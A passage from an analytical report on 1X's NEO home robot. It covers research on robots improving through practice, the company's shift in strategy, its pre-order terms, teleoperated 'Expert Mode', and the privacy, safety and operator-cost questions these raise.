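| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 autonomous, on four robots | Success above 90% after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
| Assembling boxes | 600 autonomous and 360 with an operator ready to correct mistakes | Throughput fell at first, then reached twice its starting level |

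In another test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. In making espresso and in a more varied laundry task, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. The group also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours straight.

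These are large improvements on long, difficult tasks, and the shirt results show that a robot can improve without new demonstrations during practice. But people still labelled the outcomes and reset the scenes, and Amin and colleagues say their system is not fully autonomous. The robot was a fixed pair of arms with grippers, and it practised tasks that people had already demonstrated to it. 1X has a harder goal, because it hopes practice will make NEO reliable at tasks that nobody has demonstrated and that it completes only occasionally.

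### Practice with a video model

*Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* tests a design much closer to 1X's. Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a video model to generate a plan and an IDM to extract the movements, as in UniPi. They trained both on demonstrations of eight simulated tasks, then had the system practise 12 others. It made 30 attempts at each new task per round, and the group trained both models further on the successes. Average success rates changed as follows:

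| System and judge | Before practice | After one round | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video model, perfect judge | 14.7% | 27.7% | 33.5% | 43.5% | 44.2% |
| Video model, vision-language model as judge | 17.0% | 24.4% | 28.7% | 34.4% | 38.4% |
| Policy that outputs movements directly, perfect judge | 5.6% | 12.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% | 23.2% |

This supports 1X's claim that "nonzero success" can be enough to start with. At the initial rate of 14.7%, 30 attempts yield only four or five successes on average, yet the success rate nearly doubled after one round. With an imperfect judge, the rate still rose by 21.4 percentage points over four rounds, compared with 29.5 with a perfect judge. A fourth system, which used reinforcement learning to adjust a policy, got slightly worse, falling from 9.4% to 7.7%.

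Luo and colleagues also trained a small, fast policy to imitate the improved video system, and the policy succeeded 49.2% of the time. 1X could use the same approach to avoid its 12-second wait on tasks that NEO has practised, and keep the slower video model for new requests.

The simulator reset each scene automatically and made every failure harmless. The group also tested a real arm, which had to push an object or open a drawer of a named colour. Over several rounds, the arm improved on colour combinations missing from its training data. That is encouraging, but a new colour combination is a much smaller change than going from picking up objects to ironing.

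An IDM may be able to learn almost everything from practice. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with an untrained IDM and a video model trained on recordings of people playing Minecraft. The IDM predicted which actions would reproduce the generated video, the game carried them out, and the IDM trained on the recorded result. Even a wrong prediction produced a correct training example, because the recording paired the action with its actual result. The system didn't need a judge, rewards or demonstrations with recorded actions.

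Random variation in the actions helped when the system got stuck. If it failed to mine a block, for instance, the video model kept generating the same next step until one of the random actions worked, and the IDM learned from that. After five hours of play, the system did better on the group's Minecraft tasks than the methods that did not rely on hand-written rules. In longer experiments, it learned to make an iron pickaxe.

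This could reduce 1X's need for the 400 hours of robot recordings used to train its IDM. But Ryu and colleagues' system replans repeatedly from what it currently sees, whereas NEO executes five seconds of movement without looking. Ryu and colleagues also tested it only in games and simulations, where random actions carry little risk. Random movements by NEO could injure someone, for example if it were holding a knife.

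### Alternatives to thousands of real attempts

A video model can improve without attempts on a robot if software can judge its videos. *EVA* does this by using an IDM to reward videos that lead to executable robot movements. 1X already uses measurements from its IDM to reject impossible motion, so it could use them for training too. However, real attempts would expose phantom grasps that could pass that test.

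Practice in simulation avoids breakages and resets. *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (Humanoids Daily, 2026) reports that Skild AI's robot learned to play soccer through drills based on human movement, followed by more than 140 years of simulated play against itself. A thousand real robots running day and night would need 51 days to get that much practice. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that robots should learn first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement learning in conventional simulators. The difficulty for a home robot, which 1X raised in 2024, is that somebody has to simulate objects such as shirts, cardboard and frozen jars.

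Robots can also store experience as software. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents, running on models such as GPT-6 Astra, write code for a robot, run it, revise it after seeing the result and save the parts that work for later tasks. The system averaged 91.1% success on eight real tasks and 84.4% on 42 tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark. A robot can therefore improve from its own experience without retraining a 14-billion-parameter video model after every batch of attempts.

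### The 1X World Model Lab

1X changed both its research leadership and its strategy in the first half of 2026. Eric Jang, who had joined in 2022 and helped steer the company towards video models, left nine days after the January announcement. He said he wanted a few months to catch up on research, and he remained optimistic about home robots. On 4 June, 1X announced the 1X World Model Lab and appointed Sam Sinha to lead it as Founding AI Researcher and Head of World Models. Sinha had been a founding research scientist at Luma AI, which develops image and video generators.

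The lab plans to pretrain its own video models. 1X built the January model by adapting an existing video model, and NVIDIA defines the whole family of video-based policies as models made this way. The lab's founding thesis is that "robotics is not a fine-tuning problem", meaning that a model should be trained on robot data and first-person video from the beginning instead of only at the end. Børnich made the same case in an interview with John Koetsier. Koetsier's *1X Launches Humanoid Robot World Model Lab* summarises Børnich's argument that AI breakthroughs come from giving models the right data in the right order, and that developers wrongly treat robot data as an afterthought.

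This is plausible, but 1X has published no experiment that tests it. Ant Group trained LingBot-VA 2.0 from scratch for similar reasons, and its results don't settle the question either. Pretraining also takes much more computation than adaptation, and it weakens an advantage 1X advertised in January, when it expected NEO to benefit as video models improved. With an adapted model, 1X could switch to whichever suitable video generator was best, whereas training its own means keeping up with companies that specialise in making them.

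1X also changed what it said about data. In January, it contrasted NEO with robots that depend on "data collected by human operators" and said that NEO could now collect its own. Its June list of data sources includes "dexterous remote operated robot data" as well as recordings of NEO acting by itself. Sinha said the only lasting competitive advantage in AI is the ability to collect and learn from the best mixture of data.

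The two messages do not strictly contradict each other. A robot can learn some things from its own attempts and others from operators, and Physical Intelligence's results suggest that combining them works well. Demonstrations would also help with tasks like pouring cereal, where NEO has no successes to learn from. But the June plan gives human operators a continuing role that the January press release had played down. It also lists large-scale data collection by deployed robots, and reinforcement learning on that data, as future steps. 1X said its new factory had ended the shortage of robots that had been the obstacle.

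As of early December 2026, the lab does not appear to have published a paper, a model or a test result. 1X's main technical release the following month was NEO's new hands. Vargas (2026) observed in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could use the hands for everyday chores. Some of the movements in the hands video were pre-programmed or remotely controlled, according to a *WIRED* interview cited by 钟 (2026) in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*.

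## How far has NEO got into homes, and who controls it there?

As of early December 2026, no paying customer appears to have publicly reported receiving a NEO. 1X promised to make its first deliveries by the end of 2026. *NEO Home Robot*, an overview by the consultancy ChoZan, reports that 1X has already collected training data with its robots in some employees' homes and in offices. The first customers should get a robot that does a few simple things on its own, with 1X's staff controlling it remotely for harder chores.

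### From pre-orders to deliveries

1X began taking pre-orders on 28 October 2025. According to *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), customers could pay $20,000 for priority delivery in 2026 or subscribe for $499 a month and receive the robot later. Deliveries would start mainly in the United States, and other countries would follow from 2027. Sacra's investor research report *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service* gives a six-month minimum for the subscription, so the least a customer can pay for a NEO is $2,994. ChoZan adds that buyers get a three-year warranty.

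Either option requires a $200 deposit, which buys only a place on a waiting list. Under its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), 1X promises no date for inviting a customer to complete the order, can change the price until it takes the customer's payment, and can cancel any pre-order if it returns the deposit. Customers can cancel and get the deposit back until 14 days after the invitation. A pre-order is therefore much weaker evidence of demand than a sale. The website Mentat reports more than 10,000 reservations in the first five days. Deposits on 10,000 robots would total $2 million, compared with $200 million for full payment.

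Humanoid Guide reported that 1X opened a factory in Hayward, California, in spring 2026, where it aimed to build 10,000 NEOs. Some headlines at the time said NEO was shipping, but only the factory had opened.

In July, 1X announced the new hands and said they would go on every NEO it ships. It had made hundreds of them and had the capacity to make 10,000 in 2026. Each robot needs two, so 10,000 hands would equip 5,000 robots, half the factory's target, though the capacity and the target may cover different periods. The number of hands already made is a better guide to how many robots 1X could have finished by July, and even 900 hands would have equipped only 450 robots.

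The July coverage also implies that no household had received a robot by then. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* describes the first household NEOs as still due to ship that year. In the Polish technology report *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) expected them to reach American homes at the end of 2026.

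The autumn coverage is less clear. The Russian magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) ("Humanoids have finally come into people's flats, but with one awkward catch") gives the catch as an operator in a virtual-reality headset who controls the robot. But the article describes NEO as being on sale, which has been true since pre-orders opened. Contrary Research goes further and writes that 1X has started its first consumer deployments, but no customer's account or delivery announcement seems to confirm this. Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (3 November 2026) covers a different 1X idea, a NEO head without a body that would sit on a mantelpiece and control household devices.

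1X would have good reason to publicise its first delivery, so its silence suggests that deliveries have not begun or have reached very few people, although it may have delivered some robots quietly.

### What NEO does alone

Jang, Sleeper and Børnich said that from the first day NEO would do tasks such as opening the door for guests, fetching things and turning off the lights at night. It should also be able to find its way around the home, hold a conversation and plug itself in when its battery runs low.

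1X has been less consistent about longer chores. At the launch, it said that an owner could have NEO fold laundry, organise shelves or tidy a room at the click of a button. Its product page, *NEO*, uses "Get the door" as its example of autonomy and "Laundry" as its example of Expert Mode. Both descriptions are accurate if a 1X employee does the folding through the robot, but someone who had read only the launch announcement could easily think that NEO folds laundry by itself.

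1X says that NEO "works autonomously by default", but at the launch Børnich acknowledged that "much of the work will be done by teleoperators in the ...", according to an Engadget report cited by DroneXL (2025). Both can be true only if "by default" means that NEO tries a chore alone whenever it knows how, and it doesn't yet know how to do most chores. As a rule of thumb, BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that a task is probably too much for NEO alone if it takes more than 30 seconds, which would rule out emptying a dishwasher but not opening a door.

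### Redwood and the January 2026 model

When 1X launched pre-orders, it identified NEO's AI as Redwood. On the product page, 1X calls Redwood a vision language model "for learning and performing chores around the house". By that description, Redwood is a policy closer to a VLA than to the January 2026 model.

1X does not appear to have said whether customers' robots will run the January model when they arrive. Its press release called the model an AI update for NEO, which suggests that 1X intended owners to have it, but the product page still named only Redwood in June 2026. Robots in Life, a third-party directory, lists both systems as parts of NEO's software, but it also lists a different onboard computer from the one 1X does, so it is an unreliable source on what 1X will ship.

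The two systems could divide the work. 1X says that Redwood is for "learning and repeating tasks", which suits the chores an owner asks for every day, while the January model is for requests that NEO has no robot examples of. The hardware also suits this split. NEO carries an Nvidia Jetson Thor computer, but 1X ran the January model on several processors in a server, so every request to it would need a working internet connection. The 12-second wait would also be awkward for a guest at the front door. If 1X does ship both, it will need a way to decide which system handles each request and when to suggest an Expert instead.

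### A session in Expert Mode

Suppose an owner wants the laundry folded on Tuesday morning, but NEO doesn't know how. The owner can use the phone app to add the laundry to a list of chores for an Expert and pick a time. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes both the list and the time slots, which the owner controls.

When NEO is controlled remotely, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset. BGR reports that the operators work at 1X's California headquarters, and TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, says that they are 1X employees in the United States. According to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*, 1X says that the owner has to approve remote control, and Robots in Life adds that the owner has to do so each time.

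The operator then sees the room through NEO's two fisheye cameras, whose wide lenses show much more than the task at hand. 1X says software can blur the people in the picture. The owner can also mark no-go zones in the app, such as a bedroom or study. Robots in Life also lists audio masking, which would keep the operator from hearing private conversations through NEO's four microphones.

People in the house need to know when someone is watching through NEO. The robot has a lighted ring on each side of its head, and 1X says these "Emotive Ear Rings" communicate its state, such as battery level and attention. The rings could also show that a person has taken control, but only to visitors who know what the light means. A written notice or spoken announcement at the start of each session would be harder to miss.

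When the operator finishes folding, the customer's chore is done and 1X has a recording it can use for training. 1X describes the session as "helping NEO learn while getting the job done".

According to the product page, owners can also operate NEO remotely from anywhere in the world, using the app and a headset. An owner on holiday could let a neighbour in or check that the stove is off. NEO's own software, 1X's staff and the owner can therefore each control the robot at different times.

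### What reporters saw

Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO around the time of the launch, and a human operator controlled everything it did. TBPN Digest and Fortune (2025) both report that she saw no autonomous action. According to a blog post quoted by InsideEVs, the operator was in another room, wearing a headset. The blogger concluded that NEO could not do any household task by itself.

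Stern's trial shows only how 1X chose to run one demonstration in autumn 2025, before it had the January model or the new hands. But a company about to sell a home robot has a strong reason to show a leading newspaper what the robot can do alone, so 1X's choice to use an operator throughout suggests that it did not trust NEO to work autonomously in front of a reporter.

NEO was also slow. DroneXL reports that in press demonstrations NEO took more than a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge, two minutes to fold a sweater, and five minutes to load three glasses and some dishes into a dishwasher. If operators controlled NEO in all of these demonstrations, as they did in Stern's, a person was recognising the objects and deciding what to do. Much of the delay must then have come from the robot's body, its older hands or the remote-control equipment, and better AI alone would not remove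 it.

Reactions to the trial varied. In *first humanoid home robot*, a message to an AI mailing list, Touretzky (2025) praised Stern's video for raising ethical issues about privacy, safety and human operators. He described remote operation as an interim strategy until 1X has enough training data. He also approved of the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee's criticism that 1X was following a "fake it 'til you make it" strategy. According to the summary in TBPN Digest, the hosts disagreed with Brownlee and saw remote operation as part of the business model rather than a defect.

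1X's July 2026 video of NEO's new hands shows the robot fitting light bulbs, building with LEGO and sorting grapes by colour. Engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements, according to the *WIRED* interview that 钟 cites. The video is still good evidence that the hands can make these movements, since a remotely controlled hand has to be just as dexterous as an autonomous one, but it is no evidence that NEO can decide to make them itself.

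钟 describes 1X's approach as getting soft, capable hardware into homes early, with human operators as a backstop, and improving the AI over time. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) suggests judging progress by whether NEO can do an ordinary chore from start to finish on its own. A useful demonstration would be uncut, take place in a home that 1X had not prepared, and include failed attempts.

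### Privacy

The basic objection is that Expert Mode lets a stranger look around the house. According to Particle.news, early buyers must accept both remote control and the collection of training data in their homes. A vacuum cleaner with a camera raises some of the same worries, but NEO is 5 feet 6 inches tall and can open doors and pick things up.

1X's main reply is that owners stay in charge because they choose when operators connect, where NEO may go and whether to blur people. These measures address the most obvious fear, that somebody will watch without permission, but each offers only partial protection.

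Blurring hides people, but not a letter on the table, a box of medicine or a computer screen. It also won't work perfectly. If the operator receives 30 frames a second and a person is in view for ten minutes, the software has to blur that person in 18,000 frames. At 99% accuracy, it would miss 180 of them, or six seconds of video. Blurring whole figures also makes the operator's job harder, because an operator using the robot to carry a stack of plates needs to see which way a child is about to run.

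No-go zones work best for rooms that the owner never wants NEO to clean. They help less with the kitchen or living room, where most of the chores are and the family spends its time. The owner can approve a session, but a guest or babysitter may not know that one is under way.

InsideEVs quotes a commenter who wrote of remote control, "That's not a privacy concern that's a security risk." The commenter has a point, because 1X's safeguards limit its own operators, and somebody who broke into the system would try to switch them off. A thief who stole an owner's login might gain the owner's remote control of the robot, including the ability to open the front door from inside. Unlike blurring, encryption and strict login checks would reduce this risk.

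One contributor to The Robot Report wants 1X to embrace remote work instead of treating it as a stopgap, but thinks the company would need to be open about when a person is in control. The contributor also wants the operators' anonymity protected, but owners may want to know who has been operating the robot in their home. As a compromise, 1X could record every session, show the owner the recording, and keep the operator's identity on file in case of a complaint.

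### Physical safety

1X built NEO to be gentle. It weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and has yielding limbs and a soft body made of a flexible lattice. Joint covers keep fingers from getting caught. 1X also lists a Head Injury Criterion below 250. This number combines how strongly and for how long a blow accelerates the head, and American regulators allow up to 700 in frontal car-crash tests. 1X doesn't say which kind of collision its figure describes, so it could be for a swinging arm, a walking robot or a falling one.

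That makes a large difference. At its normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, NEO has a kinetic energy of

½ · 30 · 1.4² ≈ 29 joules

If it topples and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, it gains

30 · 9.8 · 0.8 ≈ 235 joules

or eight times as much. Soft padding spreads out the force, but a robot that falls on a toddler is a greater danger than one that walks into an adult. NEO is also strong enough to lift 154 pounds and can move its hands at up to 8 metres per second, according to 1X's specifications, so its software has to keep it well below its limits near people.

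Børnich's other answer is to rule out dangerous jobs. Road to VR reports him saying NEO can't pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp. This would exclude most cooking, and it prevents some of the worst accidents whether software or a person is controlling the robot.

The limit seems inconsistent with what 1X has shown since. The January 2026 tests included ironing and steaming a shirt, and the list of tasks for the new hands includes pouring tea from a kettle and using a screwdriver. An iron has a cool handle, and 1X may have left the iron unplugged or filled the kettle with cold water. It may also let its engineers do things with NEO that it won't allow in customers' homes. But an owner who has seen the film will probably ask NEO to iron, and 1X will then have to refuse, send an Expert or relax the limit.

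Remote control also creates a hazard because the connection can fail. If it fails while an operator is using NEO to carry a glass bowl, the robot's software has to take over at once. The software could keep NEO still, but a two-legged robot has to balance even to stand still.

Failure First's *1X Technologies*, an entry in a small third-party directory, notes that 1X has published no safety white paper. Without one, outsiders have to rely on the product specifications. 1X's pre-order terms describe these specifications and its performance data as general illustrations, not a warranty. The company presents the full terms of sale only when a customer completes a purchase.

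### What the operators cost

Remote operators let 1X sell a robot that can do useful chores before its AI can do them. But every hour of remote control takes an hour of an operator's time, so the cost grows with the number of robots. The hosts in TBPN Digest expected 1X to lose money on each robot at first, because it pays American wages instead of the $2 an hour that some commentators had imagined.

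If 1X has *N* robots, each robot needs *h* hours of remote control a week, and each operator spends *u* hours a week connected, then

operators needed = *N* · *h* / *u*

1X has not published these numbers, so the following values are assumptions. Each operator works 40 hours a week and is connected for 30 of them, spending the other 10 on breaks, training and gaps between sessions. Wages, taxes and equipment cost $30 per working hour, or $40 per connected hour. The owner pays nothing extra for Expert Mode.

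The press demonstrations give a rough idea of *h*. Folding 60 garments a week at two minutes each takes two hours. One five-minute dishwasher job a day adds 35 minutes, and 25 minutes of tidying brings the total to three hours a week, which most households would consider a modest amount of help.

| Remote control per robot each week | Operators for 10,000 robots | Operators for 100,000 robots | Cost per robot each month |
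|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1,000 | 10,000 | $520 |
| 1 hour | 333 | 3,333 | $173 |
| 15 minutes | 83 | 833 | $43 |

If a subscriber used an operator for three hours a week, the operator would cost 1X more than the $499 monthly subscription, before the robot, repairs or customer support. For a buyer who pays $20,000 and uses three hours a week for three years, operators would cost $18,720, leaving $1,280 to build the robot. On these assumptions, 1X would have to limit the hours, charge for them or subsidise its early customers.

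Hiring could also limit growth more than factory output does. To support 10,000 new robots at three hours a week each, 1X would have to recruit and train 1,000 people it trusts to look inside customers' homes. A fixed staff of 100 operators could support 1,000 robots at three hours each, or 12,000 at 15 minutes each. Better autonomy would therefore improve each robot and let 1X sell more of them with the same staff.

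Scheduling matters for the same reason. Ten thousand robots, each controlled by an operator for three hours a week, would need 30,000 hours of control a week. Spread evenly over day and night, that would take about 179 operators at any moment. If owners wanted two thirds of those hours between nine and five on weekdays, while they were out, 1X would need 500 operators at once. 1X can steer some owners to quieter hours by asking them to book.

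Sacra expects operators to move from doing the chores to handling only the unusual cases. One operator could then oversee several robots and step in when one got stuck. If each of five robots needed help 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more would need it at once about 8% of the time, and at least one would have to wait. These waits are a small drawback compared with cutting the staff by up to four fifths. But the arrangement only works if NEO can detect when it is stuck and stop safely, because the operator is no longer watching every movement.

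Replacing the operator with the January 2026 model might not save money. At the model's original speed, an hour of movement takes 2.4 hours on the server, which would cost about $38 if the server has eight processors that each rent for $2 an hour. That is almost as much as the $40 for an operator. The number of processors is a guess. Faster software or cheaper chips would lower the server cost, whereas wages are unlikely to fall.

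The contributor to The Robot Report suggests accepting the human labour and selling NEO as a way for people to work remotely in homes, hotels and care homes. 1X currently limits pre-orders to personal use at home, which rules out hotels. A bigger problem is that remote workers would compete with cleaners who come in person. At $40 an hour, an operator who takes two minutes to fold a sweater costs $1.33 per sweater, while a cleaner on the same wage who takes 30 seconds costs 33 cents. To compete, NEO would need to get much faster or work in places that cleaners can't easily reach.

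1X could also hire operators in countries with lower wages. At $10 per connected hour, three hours a week would cost $130 a month instead of $520, well within the subscription price. But 1X could then no longer tell worried customers that the person looking through NEO's cameras is an employee in the United States.
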